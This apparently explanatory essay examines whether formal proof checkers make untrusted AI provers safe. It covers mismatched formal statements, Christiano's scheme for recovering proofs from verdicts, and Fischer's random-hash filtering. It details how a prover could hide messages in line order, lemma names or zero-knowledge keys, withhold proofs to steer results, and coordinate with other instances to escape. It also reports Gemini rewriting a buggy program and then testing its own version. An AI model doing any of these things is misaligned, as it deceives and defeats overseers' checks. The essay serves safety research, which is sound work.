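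The published problem left out conditions that Erdős and his colleagues presumably took for granted. *Formal Conjectures* gives a corrected version that considers only small ε and also requires a + b to be less than n + C′ log n for any chosen C′ above C. The trivial example fails this condition because, with n = 1, it would require 3 to be less than 1. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle produced a Lean proof of a substantial version, which *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) translates into ordinary mathematics. The proof shows that for any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂ there are infinitely many examples in which a + b − n lies between C₁ log n and C₂ log n, and a and b are both well below n.

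In two other cases, an AI did settle a formal statement that differed from the intended problem:

| Problem | Intended problem | Formal statement |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős 918 | Is there a graph with ℵ₂ vertices that needs ℵ₂ colours, although every part of it with ℵ₁ vertices needs **at most** ℵ₀? | The same, except that every such part needs **exactly** ℵ₀ colours |
| Erdős 124 | Is every large enough whole number a sum of distinct powers of certain bases, if the powers start from **any chosen exponent**? | The same, except that the powers start from **exponent 0**, so 1 is always available |

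In problem 918, ℵ₀ is the size of the set of whole numbers, and ℵ₁ and ℵ₂ are the next two infinite sizes. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined in pairs. Joined vertices must have different colours. A "part" here is a selection of vertices with all the connections between them. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, found a trivial solution to a draft of the formal statement.

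A short argument answers the draft question. Suppose such a graph exists, and take any ℵ₁ of its vertices. By the draft's condition, they can be coloured with ℵ₀ colours. Since there are more vertices than colours, at least one colour must cover ℵ₁ vertices. No two of these are joined, so they form a part with ℵ₁ vertices that needs only one colour. The draft required exactly ℵ₀, so no such graph exists. This does not answer the intended question, which requires at most ℵ₀ colours, because one colour meets that condition.

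The bases in problem 124 must satisfy a condition on their size, as 3, 4 and 7 do. Erdős and three colleagues asked the harder question in 1996, for bases with no common factor. Aristotle proved the easier version in Lean, with an argument about as difficult as a mathematics olympiad problem. Nobody cheated, and the kernel made no mistake. Boris Alexeev, the mathematician who ran Aristotle, said that it had solved "a" version of the problem but not "the" version, and agreed that the 1996 question was still open.

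### How often statements go wrong

Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have corrected 291 mismatches of this kind. In 48 per cent of them, the formal version misrepresented the original, for example by omitting a condition. In another 35 per cent, the writer overlooked how Lean treats some object or operation. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0.

One faulty definition was meant to pick out polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. It required an odd coefficient for every power of the variable, including powers above the polynomial's highest, where the coefficients are all 0. Because 0 is even, no polynomial met the definition, and any theorem about "every polynomial with odd coefficients" would have been true only because there were none.

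An audit of 100 statements from the collection found at least 14 that did not match the original. Seven differed slightly but were still valid problems of at least the same difficulty, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. The weaker statements are the most dangerous for anyone who acts on the verdicts, because they can produce a 1 that people misread, whereas an impossible statement can only produce a 0. Three in a hundred is a small share, but every statement in the collection has to pass review by people who know both Lean and the mathematics.

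The contributors also prove simple facts about each new definition to check that it behaves as expected, and they regularly run AlphaProof to try to prove or disprove the statements. When it succeeds on an open problem, this is usually because the statement was wrong.

If people fix the formal statement before the prover starts, as Yudkowsky's dialogue requires, the prover can exploit a mismatch between that statement and what they meant, but it cannot introduce one. Mathematicians have already benefited from having a statement fixed in advance. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, that he had found with Anthropic's Claude Fable. The conjecture's formal statement was already in the collection, and a Lean proof written against it confirmed the result.

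The same safeguard is weaker if an AI also helps to write the statement. *Formal Conjectures* reports that most recent contributors use AI tools for this. One commenter on *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* writes the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any errors are his own and, he hopes, random. A random error may be harmless, but an untrusted AI could choose a harmful one.

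### Programs and their specifications

Sarma and Hay wrote in 2017 that people mostly used theorem provers to verify critical software and hardware. Here the formal statement is a specification, a precise description of what the program should do. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that its output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input.

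Software can add another mismatch, because people usually write programs in languages such as Python, which a proof assistant cannot reason about directly. Somebody has to translate the program or build a formal model of the language, and the proof then applies to that translation or model. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* describes a similar problem in testing. An early version of Google's Gemini was given a sorting program that contained a deliberate mistake and asked to write a test that would try the program on many inputs. Gemini rewrote the program correctly, tested its own version and reported success. A formal proof about the rewritten program would also have been valid, but it would not have applied to the program that people intended to run.

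A reader of the essay suggests writing the software in Lean from the start. This would remove the translation, but the result would still pass through a compiler. Axioms can cause problems too, because a proof that uses the axiom of choice can show that a solution exists without giving any way to compute it. Someone who wanted a working program would then have only a valid theorem.

### Which errors get through

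AI answers written in ordinary language contain some errors that a formal verifier would catch and others that it would miss. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a research agent called Aletheia on the 700 Erdős problems then listed as open on Thomas Bloom's website. The agent's own checker, which also worked in ordinary language, narrowed the answers to about 200. Mathematicians graded these and found 137 fundamentally flawed. A formal verifier would have rejected all 137 arguments as written, because each had at least one step that did not follow.

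The other 63 answers were technically correct, but only 13 of them addressed the problem Erdős had intended. If someone had formalized the remaining 50 in Lean with the same misreading of the question, the kernel would have accepted every one. Feng and colleagues say that formal verification cannot help with this. In most cases Aletheia had given a technical term a different but legitimate meaning. The mistake in Problem 75 was harder to spot. The website had accurately copied flawed wording from one of Erdős's papers, and Aletheia had correctly solved a non-trivial problem, so the proof did not look suspiciously easy. The team learned of the mistake only by consulting outside experts.

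People usually discover a mismatch when they notice that the accepted proof is suspiciously short. In Yudkowsky's system, nobody reads the proof. Its operators would have received only a verdict on the draft of problem 918, and could have announced that Erdős's question was settled. They would have to look for mismatches in advance, by testing their definitions on cases with known answers and by having older, better-understood provers try to prove both the statement and its negation.

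They could also prefer theorems that need few definitions. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, describes the risk of mismatch as relatively low because the problems generally involve only whole numbers and elementary operations. The theorems at the end of Alice and Bob's dialogue, about AIs that build other AIs, would need many new definitions that nobody has tested in this way.

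## What the text of a valid proof can carry

If the formal statement is exactly the one people meant and the verifier has no faults, a verdict of 1 settles the theorem. But anyone who then reads the proof is reading a text the prover chose. Any provable theorem has many proofs, and the verifier accepts all of them. The prover can choose among them to send a message, or to show mathematicians some ideas and withhold others.

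### Room for a message

Even the five-line proof of A → A can carry some information in the order of its lines. Line 3 has to come after lines 1 and 2, and line 5 has to come last, but lines 1 and 2 can swap places and line 4 can go anywhere before line 5. That makes eight valid orders, and the verifier would return 1 for each of them. If a prover and a reader had agreed on a list of eight messages, the prover could send any one of them, or three bits of information, by choosing the order.

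The long proof with forty free swaps can carry forty bits, or eight letters at five bits each. If a million-line proof allowed one such swap in every ten lines, it could carry 20,000 letters, or about 4,000 English words.

A prover can also add lines that no later line uses. Axiom K, P → (Q → P), allows any statement in place of P, so the prover can write an instance in which P is thousands of symbols long and encodes a message. The line is a valid instance of the axiom and the proof still ends with the theorem, so the verifier would accept it. It is even easier to put a message in a name. Long proofs in Lean usually rely on lemmas, which are named intermediate results, and the kernel would accept a lemma whose name was an English sentence with underscores for spaces.

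In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano warns that a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis could contain an encoded threat that tricks people into giving the AI more influence. An encoded message could also be meant for a later AI that learns from published proofs and knows the same code.

The operators could remove much of this freedom with a simple program that deletes unused lines, replaces every name with a number and puts the remaining lines into a standard order. All eight versions of the five-line proof would then be identical. But the program would not turn a proof that uses one set of lemmas into a proof that uses another.

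### Lemmas that readers reuse

A proof's lemmas can matter more to mathematicians than the theorem. One reader of Christiano's post asked what anybody could do with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that they could not do by assuming it. Another replied that such a proof would almost certainly reveal deeper and more general structures, as famous proofs have done before. In proving Fermat's Last Theorem, Andrew Wiles made great progress on the much more general modularity conjecture, which mathematicians proved in full a few years later. Solving cubic equations led to complex numbers, because calculating a real solution sometimes requires square roots of negative numbers along the way.

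An AI that can prove a theorem in several ways can influence which tools a field has, without hiding anything. If its proof uses a certain new method, mathematicians may spend years on that method and its consequences and never learn that there was another way to prove the theorem.

In the comments on *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Vladimir Nesov argued that if the AI would never risk getting caught in a lie, people should just ask it their questions in plain English. Another commenter, jimrandomh, replied that the proof checker would stop false information, but the danger was a true answer "optimized against you", which could be "correct, honest, and maximally poisonous". On this view, the remedy is to give the AI no choice except whether its answer is correct.

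### Why zero-knowledge proofs do not help

Zero-knowledge proofs, which come from cryptography, sound ideal for this purpose because they convince the person checking them that a statement is true and teach that person nothing else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s.

In a standard example, the prover claims that it can colour the vertices of a graph with three colours so that joined vertices always differ. Any question about whether a theorem has a proof of at most a certain length can be turned into one of this form. In each round, the prover shuffles the three colours at random and puts each vertex's colour in a locked box. The verifier picks two joined vertices at random, and the prover hands over the keys to their boxes. The prover passes the round if the two colours differ. If it has no valid colouring, at least one joined pair is wrong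 in every round. In a graph with 1,000 connections, the verifier therefore has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching it in each round, and its chance of escaping detection for 10,000 rounds is below one in 20,000.

An honest prover shows the verifier only two different colours in random order, which the verifier could have produced by itself. This protects the prover's secret from the verifier, but the operators need protection from the prover. In a digital version, each box is a scrambled combination of the colour and a long number, the key, which the prover discloses to open the box. The prover should pick the key at random, but the verifier cannot tell whether it did. If a key has room for 32 characters, a dishonest prover can fill the first 16 with text and the rest with random characters. By repeating the same text in every key of a round, it can deliver that text whichever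 boxes the verifier opens, so 10,000 rounds can carry 160,000 characters.

Zero-knowledge proofs limit what an honest prover reveals, but a dishonest prover can still encode information in them. If the operators chose the keys themselves, they could open every box, which would be no better than reading the whole proof. If they destroyed the record and kept only the verdict, they would learn no more than they would from an ordinary verifier's verdict.

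### Recovering a proof from verdicts

Christiano also starts with a scheme in which a filter checks whatever the AI sends and reports to people only whether it passed. The filter accepts messages for a fixed period, say ten minutes, and always reports exactly when that period ends. If it reported as soon as a proof arrived, the AI could convey about nine more bits by choosing which of the 600 seconds to send it in.

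People now have a safe answer but no proof. Christiano gets the proof back with a trick that is standard in computer science, which is to ask a long series of yes-or-no questions. The operators put each question to a fresh prover and destroy or release it afterwards:

1. They ask for a proof one bit long, then two bits, and so on, until the verdict is 1. This gives the length.
2. They ask for a proof of that length that begins with 0. If the verdict is 0, they ask for one that begins with 1. This gives the first bit.
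3. They ask for a proof that begins with the bits they already have followed by a 0 and, if that fails, by a 1. They repeat this until they have every bit.

The scheme assumes honest provers, meaning that each one supplies a suitable proof whenever it can find one. Christiano hoped to ensure this with rewards and punishments, but later conceded that it would not work.

Suppose the verifier accepts only the strings 011, 101 and 110, and that the provers can find all three. The questions go like this:

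| Question to a fresh prover | Strings that would pass | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Can you find a proof of length 1? | none | 0 |
| Of length 2? | none | 0 |
| Of length 3? | 011, 101, 110 | 1 |
| Of length 3, beginning with 0? | 011 | 1 |
| Beginning with 00? | none | 0 |
| Beginning with 010? | none | 0 |

The proof begins with 0 but not with 00, so its second bit must be 1. It does not begin with 010, so its third bit must also be 1. The operators have recovered 011, the first accepted string in dictionary order, and can run it through the verifier as a final check.

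Suppose all the provers prefer that people read 110. If the operators simply asked for a proof, they would receive 110. Here, the prover that gets the third question can still send 110, but the filter discards the text and reports 1, as it would for 011. The prover that gets the fourth question can obtain a 1 only by sending 011. A prover can bring about 110 only by staying silent when it could have answered.

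Nesov applied his point about plain English to this procedure too, arguing that if punishment can make the provers honest, the operators might as well ask for the shortest proof. Christiano replied that the operators can punish a lie only if they can detect it. An AI that sent a longer proof and called it the shortest would run little risk, because nobody could show that a shorter one existed. With the filter, the AI cannot falsely claim success and can deceive people only by withholding a proof it has, so the operators only need to make failure unattractive.

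Another reader suggested asking only one question and having the AI attach a second proof that its answer is the shortest possible. Christiano thought this would ask too much. He expected that a hundred clever people could prove the Riemann hypothesis in a hundred years, but very much doubted that they could prove they had found its shortest proof. In principle, a computer could check every shorter string, but the commenter who described this method considered it hopeless beyond about 2^70 strings, and even a 71-bit proof has that many shorter strings to check.

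The procedure therefore yields the shortest proof that the provers can find, which may not be the shortest there is. If none of them could find 011, the question about proofs beginning with 0 would receive a verdict of 0, and the operators would get 101. The result would then depend on the provers' abilities, though still not on their wishes. Provers that had learned only one branch of mathematics would return proofs from that branch. Christiano claims that the AI has "exactly zero influence" over the solution only in a sense that he says is difficult to formalise because of this dependence on ability.

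### Eighty questions for a trillion bits

A proof of n bits takes about 2n questions, n to find the length and n to find the bits. A trillion-bit proof would take about two trillion questions. Asked one after another at ten minutes each, they would take 38 million years.

Christiano's faster version needs about 80. The operators first find the length by repeated halving, asking for a proof of at most half a trillion bits, then a quarter or three-quarters of a trillion, depending on the verdict. Forty halvings are enough because 2^40 is slightly more than a trillion.

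As jimrandomh noticed, the operators cannot find the text in the same way. Forty yes-or-no answers can distinguish only about a trillion possibilities, but there are 2 to the power of a trillion strings that are a trillion bits long. So the operators let the last prover's entire message out. To make this safe, they first add constraints until only one message can pass.

Each constraint requires the number of 1s in a random set of positions in the string to be even or odd, according to a coin toss. On average, half of all strings satisfy it. Suppose the choice is between 011, 101 and 110, and the operators draw a constraint that requires an odd number of 1s in the first two positions. This rules out 110, which has two there. If the next constraint requires an odd number of 1s in the first position alone, it rules out 011 as well. The last prover must then send 101 or fail.

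Other constraints would have left 011 or 110, so the operators receive a random proof instead of the first in dictionary order. An advantage of a random draw is that, unlike dictionary order, it hardly depends on how people chose to write proofs as bits.

If N proofs would pass the verifier, about N/2^k of them also satisfy k constraints. The operators do not know N, but they can find a suitable k with the provers' help. They draw up one long list of constraints, ask for a proof that satisfies the first half, and then adjust the number by binary search, as before. This works because a proof that satisfies the first 500 constraints also satisfies the first 499. The number they need cannot be much larger than the length of the proof in bits, so another forty questions are enough. All eighty questions would take a little over thirteen hours, and Christiano thought the operators could safely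 ask a few of them at the same time.

Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani introduced the method of random constraints in 1986 to show that problems with one solution are, in a certain sense, as hard as problems with many. Trevisan (2010), in *CS254*, his notes for a Stanford course, proves that the method works if the operators impose k + 2 constraints, where 2^k ≤ N < 2^(k+1) and N is the number of solutions.

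For k = 10, there are between 1,024 and 2,047 proofs and twelve constraints. Any particular proof satisfies all twelve with a probability of 1 in 2^12, or 1 in 4,096. Whether it does tells nothing about whether any other given proof does. So even when it passes, the expected number of other proofs that pass is at most 2,046/4,096, which is less than a half. At least half the time, then, it passes alone. Each proof therefore has at least a 1 in 8,192 chance of being the only one that passes. Two proofs cannot both be the only one, so these chances add up:

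1,024 × 1/8,192 = 1/8.

The same calculation shows that the draw is nearly fair. Each proof's chance of being the only one that passes is between 1 in 8,192 and 1 in 4,096, so no proof is more than twice as likely to win as any other.

A success rate of one in eight is enough, because the operators can draw new constraints and try again. The chance that 52 attempts all fail is below one in a thousand. To test whether more than one proof still passes, they can ask a fresh prover for two different proofs that both satisfy the constraints. These questions are in addition to the eighty. If this test missed a second proof, the last prover could choose between the two, and by the N-fold bound that choice would at most double the risk of picking one at random.

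The forty questions about the number of constraints, k, are essential because a computer without a prover to consult has to guess k. Dell, Kabanets and colleagues report in *Is Valiant–Vazirani’s Isolation Probability Improvable?* that the original method then isolates a single solution with a probability of the order of 1/n, where n is the number of bits in a solution. For a trillion bits, this probability is far too low to be useful. They also prove that an efficient procedure could isolate a solution more than two-thirds of the time only if reasonably small circuits could solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which they consider unlikely.

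This barrier does not stop Christiano's operators, because they already have a solver for such problems. Dell and colleagues note that isolation is trivial for anyone with a fast solver. Such a person can find one solution bit by bit, as in Christiano's slow procedure, and then write a constraint that only this solution satisfies.

### Drawing at random from good-enough solutions

*How to safely use an optimizer* (Fischer, 2024) uses almost the same mathematics for a broader purpose. It considers an untrustworthy AI that can find proofs and also designs for machines, proteins or programs, as long as the operators have a program that scores the result. The operators set a threshold and treat any design that passes it as good enough, rather than asking for the best one.

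The operators then draw a random hash function, a rule that gives every possible output a number from 0 to m − 1, and accept only outputs whose number is 0. Let S be the number of good-enough outputs and D the number of those that are dangerous. Fischer proves that

- the chance that any dangerous output gets through is at most D/m;
- the chance that no good-enough output gets through is less than m/S.

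If D is much smaller than S, the operators can choose an m between them and make both chances small. The long proof has 1.1 trillion versions, of which 1.1 million are harmful. If every version is allowed through, a hostile prover that can recognise a harmful one does harm every time. With m at one billion, about 1,100 versions get through, and the chance that any of them is harmful is about one in 900. The chance that none gets through is less than one in a thousand. The operators don't need to be able to recognise harmful versions to reduce the risk this way.

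If the operators raise m until it is close to S, only about one version gets through, and it is close to a uniform random draw from everything good enough. *How to safely use an optimizer* points out that this approximates a quantilizer. But the designers do not have to build the randomness into the AI, because the operators draw the hash function themselves and the checking program can confirm that an output hashes to the right number.

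The prover has to work harder, since it must find an output that is good enough and also has the number 0. Fischer thinks this extra difficulty may even help. If the prover has limited abilities, the operators may not need to exclude every dangerous output. It may be enough to make the few that get through too hard to find, as long as the good outputs don't become harder to find faster than the dangerous ones do.

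He does not know how to choose m in practice, because nobody knows S or D. The operators could start with a large m and lower it whenever they receive no answer, but he warns that a deceptive AI might withhold its answer until a dangerous output was allowed. Christiano's method does not require guessing the number of constraints, but it relies on the provers' honesty in the same way.

One commenter argued that even a tiny amount of choice could be enough for a hostile AI. In the commenter's example, an AI planning a cure for cancer has to pick one of two respectable databases, one of which has a history of insecure default passwords. The AI picks that one in every plan, and the weakness eventually allows the AI itself to leak. The reply was that Fischer's method would leave an AI far less freedom than this. If two outputs get through, the AI may choose between two complete plans selected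 by chance, but it cannot change the detail it cares about, and both plans may well use the safer database.

### When a typical solution is harmful

Random choice protects people only if most of the acceptable solutions are harmless. Fischer expects them to be, because a plan to take over the world is very hard to devise, so outputs that contain one should be extremely rare. By the same reasoning, programs with a hidden back door that depends on an unusual compiler fault should be a tiny share of all the programs that do the job, so a random draw would almost never produce one.

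The commenter with the database example thought this had the danger backwards. Computer systems are insecure unless somebody works hard to secure them, so most plans that leave out security will be vulnerable. The operators might request dozens of plans for the cancer project, study each one and find nothing suspicious. Yet every plan could leave the default password on its databases, because the operators asked for a cure and didn't mention passwords. Within a day, strangers could copy the AI and remove its safety training. This could happen without any hostile choice, and picking a different plan at random would not prevent it.

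Fischer agreed that his method does not address such omissions. He thought they would be easier to deal with, because the operators would be defending themselves against accidents and other people, no longer against a superior intelligence that had selected the plan. He would also restrict the method to modest goals. A request for 10^30 paperclips would go badly however the operators chose among the answers, since almost any successful plan would require enormous power over the world.

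Proofs can have the same problem. In the earlier example of a theorem with three proofs, one proof used a result that would help people break encryption, and a random draw would have avoided it two times in three. If all three proofs had used that result, Christiano's procedure would have delivered it every time, and so would a perfectly benevolent prover. Christiano raises this possibility with the example that perhaps "almost all cancer cures also wipe out humanity".

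## What a missing proof can carry

Christiano's procedure needs honest provers, but nothing forces them to be honest. A prover cannot fake a verdict of 1, but it can get a 0 by sending an empty file. The commenter apophenia pointed out beneath *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* that an AI can therefore choose some of the bits that people receive.

### Three causes of a 0

If the verifier works correctly, a verdict of 0 has one of three causes:

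1. No proof exists.
2. A proof exists, but the prover did not find one.
3. The prover found a proof and withheld it.

The operators receive the same bit in every case, and no program can always tell them whether a proof exists. *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn't know* explains why using the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given computer program will ever stop. Suppose a machine always reported correctly whether a statement has a proof. Someone could use it to check whether there is a proof that a given program stops after some number of steps. If there is a proof, the program stops, provided that what the axioms imply about whole numbers is true. If there is no proof, the program runs for ever, because a program that stopped after 5,000 steps could be proved to stop by going through all 5,000. The machine would therefore solve the halting problem for every program,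 which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

Asking for a ZF proof that a theorem has no ZF proof is also useless. Inconsistent axioms prove everything, so such a proof would show that ZF is consistent, and ZF cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. People sometimes know from outside the theory that they will get a 0. For example, if ZFC is consistent, anyone who asks for a ZFC proof that Aaronson and Yedidia's 7,918-state machine runs for ever will get a 0. But Aaronson and Yedidia designed the machine to have this property, and people rarely know that a theorem they want to use is unprovable.

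If a proof does exist, the reason the prover replied 0 depends on what it had found by then. The operators might judge this from the prover's record on other theorems. But Fischer doubts that people can measure either a system's strength or a task's difficulty on a single scale, and a deceptive system could pretend to be weaker than it is.

A 0 is also less informative if the prover may have a dishonest motive. Suppose that ten of every 20 theorems like this one have proofs, and that an honest prover finds nine of the ten. It returns 0 for the other eleven theorems, only one of which has a proof, so after a 0 the chance that a proof exists is one in eleven. A prover that withheld every proof would return 0 for all 20, and the chance would still be one in two. Operators who mistook this prover for the honest one would give up on theorems that had an even chance of being provable.

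### Asking for the negation as well

The operators can guard against part of this error by asking for a proof of the theorem T and, separately, for a proof that T is false:

| Verdict on T | Verdict on not-T | What the operators learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | T has a proof |
| 0 | 1 | T has a refutation |
| 0 | 0 | Neither question produced a proof, for whatever reason |
| 1 | 1 | The axioms are inconsistent or the verifier is faulty |

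By withholding a proof of T, a prover can move the operators from the first row to the third, but never to the second. If the operators had asked only about T, they might have taken a 0 as a sign that T was false. Now they will believe T is false only if the prover refutes it, which it cannot do. The added question also gives the prover no more freedom, because at most one of T and its negation has a proof if the axioms are consistent.

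For some statements, the pair of questions also rules out the first cause. For example, a finite but extremely long calculation would settle whether White can force a win at chess, so either the statement or its negation has a proof. Two 0s would then mean that the prover had failed to find the proof or was hiding it, and the operators could not tell which.

### Silence over many questions

The prover can only change a verdict from 1 to 0, by withholding a proof, so it can influence only the verdicts on theorems it can prove. Suppose the operators ask about t theorems and the prover can prove s of them. It can choose any pattern of 1s and 0s for those s theorems, and the rest are always 0, so it can produce 2^s possible sequences of verdicts. The maximum is 2^t, when it can prove every theorem. With 20 questions, the maximum is 1,048,576 sequences, but a prover that could prove only six of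 the theorems would have 64. The operators do not know s, because they see a 0 both when the prover can't prove a theorem and when it withholds a proof.

An honest prover also makes mistakes, so it is a fairer standard than a coin toss for judging the harm that silence can do. Suppose an honest prover would miss one provable theorem in ten, independently each time, and let R be the risk of harm from relying on it. It would return a 0 for a single provable theorem with probability 0.1, so by the earlier bound, h(m*) ≤ R / p(m*), a hostile prover that withholds one proof can make harm at most ten times as likely. If the hostile prover can prove all 20 theorems and withholds a chosen ten, an honest prover would produce that exact pattern with probability 0.1^10 × 0.9^10, or about 3.5 in 100 billion, and the bound rises to about 29 billion times R.

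The prover's influence also grows when people choose each question based on the last verdict. A laboratory with two designs for a machine might ask for a proof that the first meets its specification, and turn to the second only if the verdict is 0. A prover that prefers the second design can get it built by withholding the first proof and supplying the second, even though both verdicts correctly reflect what the verifier received.

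Some series of questions let the prover convey much less information. If the operators slowly relax Fischer's random constraint and stop at the first 1, the prover chooses only when to answer, if at all. Twenty questions then have 21 possible outcomes instead of more than a million, although the prover has more proofs to choose from if it waits.

### Getting the wrong proof by staying silent

In the earlier example, the verifier accepts 011, 101 and 110, and honest provers lead the operators to 011. Suppose instead that the provers want people to read 110. Once the operators know that the length is three, the questions go like this:

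| Question to a fresh prover | Strings that would pass | What the prover does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can you find a proof beginning with 0? | 011 | Withholds it | 0 |
| Beginning with 10? | 101 | Withholds it | 0 |
| Beginning with 110? | 110 | Sends it | 1 |

The operators recover 110 because two provers withheld their proofs. If the first of these provers alone had withheld its proof, the operators would have recovered 101. Either string passes the verifier, so they have no reason to suspect anything.

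In the eighty-question version, one prover's silence can do far more. Suppose honest provers could satisfy the first 1,000 random constraints on the list, and the operators search for that number between 0 and 1,023. They first ask about 512. If that prover stays silent, they look only below 512, and honest answers from all the later provers lead them to 511. About 2^489 proofs would then pass, and the last prover could send any of them. The operators' test for a second proof would reveal the problem only if the prover taking it was honest. Two silent provers could therefore give back to the last prover almost all the freedom that the constraints were meant to remove.

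### The price of silence

Christiano tried to give the AI too much to lose by withholding a proof. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, the owner of a genie in a bottle can either destroy it or release it into another world, where it can do no harm to ours. The genie wants release more than anything else, including the end of civilisation. A real AI might want a reward button to be pressed before a punishment button is. After each question, the operators would destroy the AI and press the reward button if the verdict was 1 or the punishment button if it was 0.

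Because they punish every 0, they don't have to find out why a prover failed. An AI that could not find a proof is punished too, but Christiano pointed out that it has no decision to make. Nothing it could send would change the verdict, so the threat cannot distort its behaviour. An AI that has a proof can avoid punishment by sending it.

He foresaw one way around the threat. An AI might accept punishment if its silence helped a later AI escape, and the later AI repaid it by having the first AI's reward button pressed many times. He therefore stipulated that the first AI should care most about which button was pressed first.

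### Could the provers cooperate?

Yudkowsky objected in the comments that the genies could act together even though they couldn't send each other messages. He appealed to timeless decision theory, his own account of rational choice, in which an agent chooses as though it were also deciding what similar agents will do. Each genie could work out that the others were in the same position and look for a Schelling point, an option that stands out enough for everyone to pick it without discussion. Genies with different goals could still do this if they all did better by coordinating.

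The commenter jimrandomh replied that under Christiano's assumptions they would do worse. The table below illustrates the argument with invented numbers. A prover gains 100 from the reward for answering. Each prover that stays silent brings a takeover closer, which is worth 10 to each of the two provers under the assumed goal and 60 under a different one. Each cell gives prover 1's total, then prover 2's.

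| What the two provers do | Assumed goal | Different goal |
|---|---|---|
| Both answer | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
| Only prover 1 stays silent | 10, 110 | 60, 160 |
| Only prover 2 stays silent | 110, 10 | 160, 60 |
| Both stay silent | 20, 20 | 120, 120 |

Under the assumed goal, both provers prefer answering together, at 100 each, to staying silent together, at 20 each, so perfect coordination would only help them to be honest. (jimrandomh's genies would not trade their reward for any amount of takeover, a preference that finite numbers can't represent.) Under the different goal, each prover still does better by answering, whatever the other does, but both prefer joint silence, at 120 each, to joint honesty, at 100 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who each do the best thing for themselves end up worse off than if they had cooperated. With eighty provers, it would be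 enough for each silence to be worth 2 to every prover, because eighty silences would then be worth 160 to each.

So the reply is correct for one goal but fails for another that differs only in a number. jimrandomh accepted this, and thought the scheme's real weakness was that the assumptions about the genie's goal were very unlikely to hold. For instance, a genie that took over the world might find an unforeseen way to undo its punishment.

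Another commenter, nshepperd, imagined genies that wanted paperclips, staples, buckets and spoons respectively. They might agree to send only proofs that carried the same harmful message, which would lead people to release an AI that made some of each. Christiano agreed that this would break his scheme if it were possible. He needed genies that valued people's generosity now above ruling the world later, and suggested an AI that only wanted to produce its first paperclip as soon as possible. Deciding how to divide the gains is itself hard. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats it as a bargaining problem between agents that have different values, cannot affect one another and are uncertain what the others want.

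Nesov argued that a genie of this kind only maximises utility and isn't trying to save itself. If control of the real world has any value to it, he said, its instances will coordinate to get that control. He suggested treating all the genies as making one decision that determines what each of them does, in which case splitting one request into many questions would add no security. jimrandomh replied that Nesov was presenting his disagreement with an assumption as a flaw in the proof.

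That was a fair description, but the threat depends almost entirely on the assumption. It works only if people specified the prover's goal correctly, so it cannot protect them from a mistake in specifying it. Christiano believed that giving an AI a simple goal about buttons would be far easier than giving it human values. DanArmak replied that the goal would still have to survive as the AI rewrote itself, which might be the hardest part of the problem, and that the AI might find a loophole in the definition of pressing a button.

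### Commitments made before the answer is known

In April 2012, Wei Dai, known for his work on decision theory, asked Christiano whether he still believed in the scheme and referred him to *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. In that thought experiment, an AI that wants only paperclips learns that the millionth digit of pi is odd. Because it is odd, the AI controls a universe that could hold 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. If the digit had been even, an AI that wants only staples would have controlled a universe that could hold 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples. The staple-maker now asks for control, arguing that before either knew the digit, both would have agreed to swap control, since a 50% chance of 10^20 is far better than a 50% chance of 10^10.

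Wei Dai suggested that a genie might similarly commit to cooperating before it looked for a proof, when it did not yet know whether it would be a winner or a loser. This could work because Christiano's scheme punishes many provers through no fault of their own. Suppose the operators question 100 provers and half of the questions have no answer that would pass. If everyone is honest, 50 provers get their reward. Now suppose that if ten provers that could have answered stayed silent, this would free an AI able to secure the reward for the 50 unlucky ones. Then 90 out of 100 get it. Before it starts searching, even a prover that cares only about its own reward prefers a 90 per cent chance to a 50 per cent chance.

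The example favors the provers, because operators who punish each failure at once leave a freed AI little time to help. It is also unclear whether a rational agent would keep such a bargain after finding its proof, since answering would then guarantee the reward. In the discussion of the pi example, Nesov first argued that the AI in control should keep everything. He then decided he was confused about the problem, and Wei Dai said he was too. Christiano was still helping to work on a variant in September 2013, according to *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*.

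Christiano gave up the scheme without waiting for the answer. He had already added a note comparing his argument with Newcomb's problem. In that puzzle, a player can take a closed box alone or also take a second box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would leave the second. Taking both always adds a thousand dollars to whatever the closed box holds, yet players who take both usually find the closed box empty. Christiano thinks that a rational AI need not take both. But his case for honesty had the same form as the argument for taking both, since it relied on the claim that answering was better for each genie whatever the others did. He replied to Wei Dai that he had learned a great deal since writing the post and that "this scheme doesn't work", and a second note in the post repeats this.

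The retraction concerns the provers' motives. A sound verifier still cannot return a 1 for a false theorem, and the mathematics of the random constraints is unchanged. But without a reason to expect the provers to be honest, operators can no longer assume that the provers have not influenced a string recovered from a series of verdicts.

### Programs that read each other's code

Yudkowsky and Christiano later helped prove a result about cooperation without messages. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) is about two programs that play the game once, after each has read the other's source code. Yudkowsky presumably had this work in mind when he made Bob insist that there is proof that AIs can coordinate.

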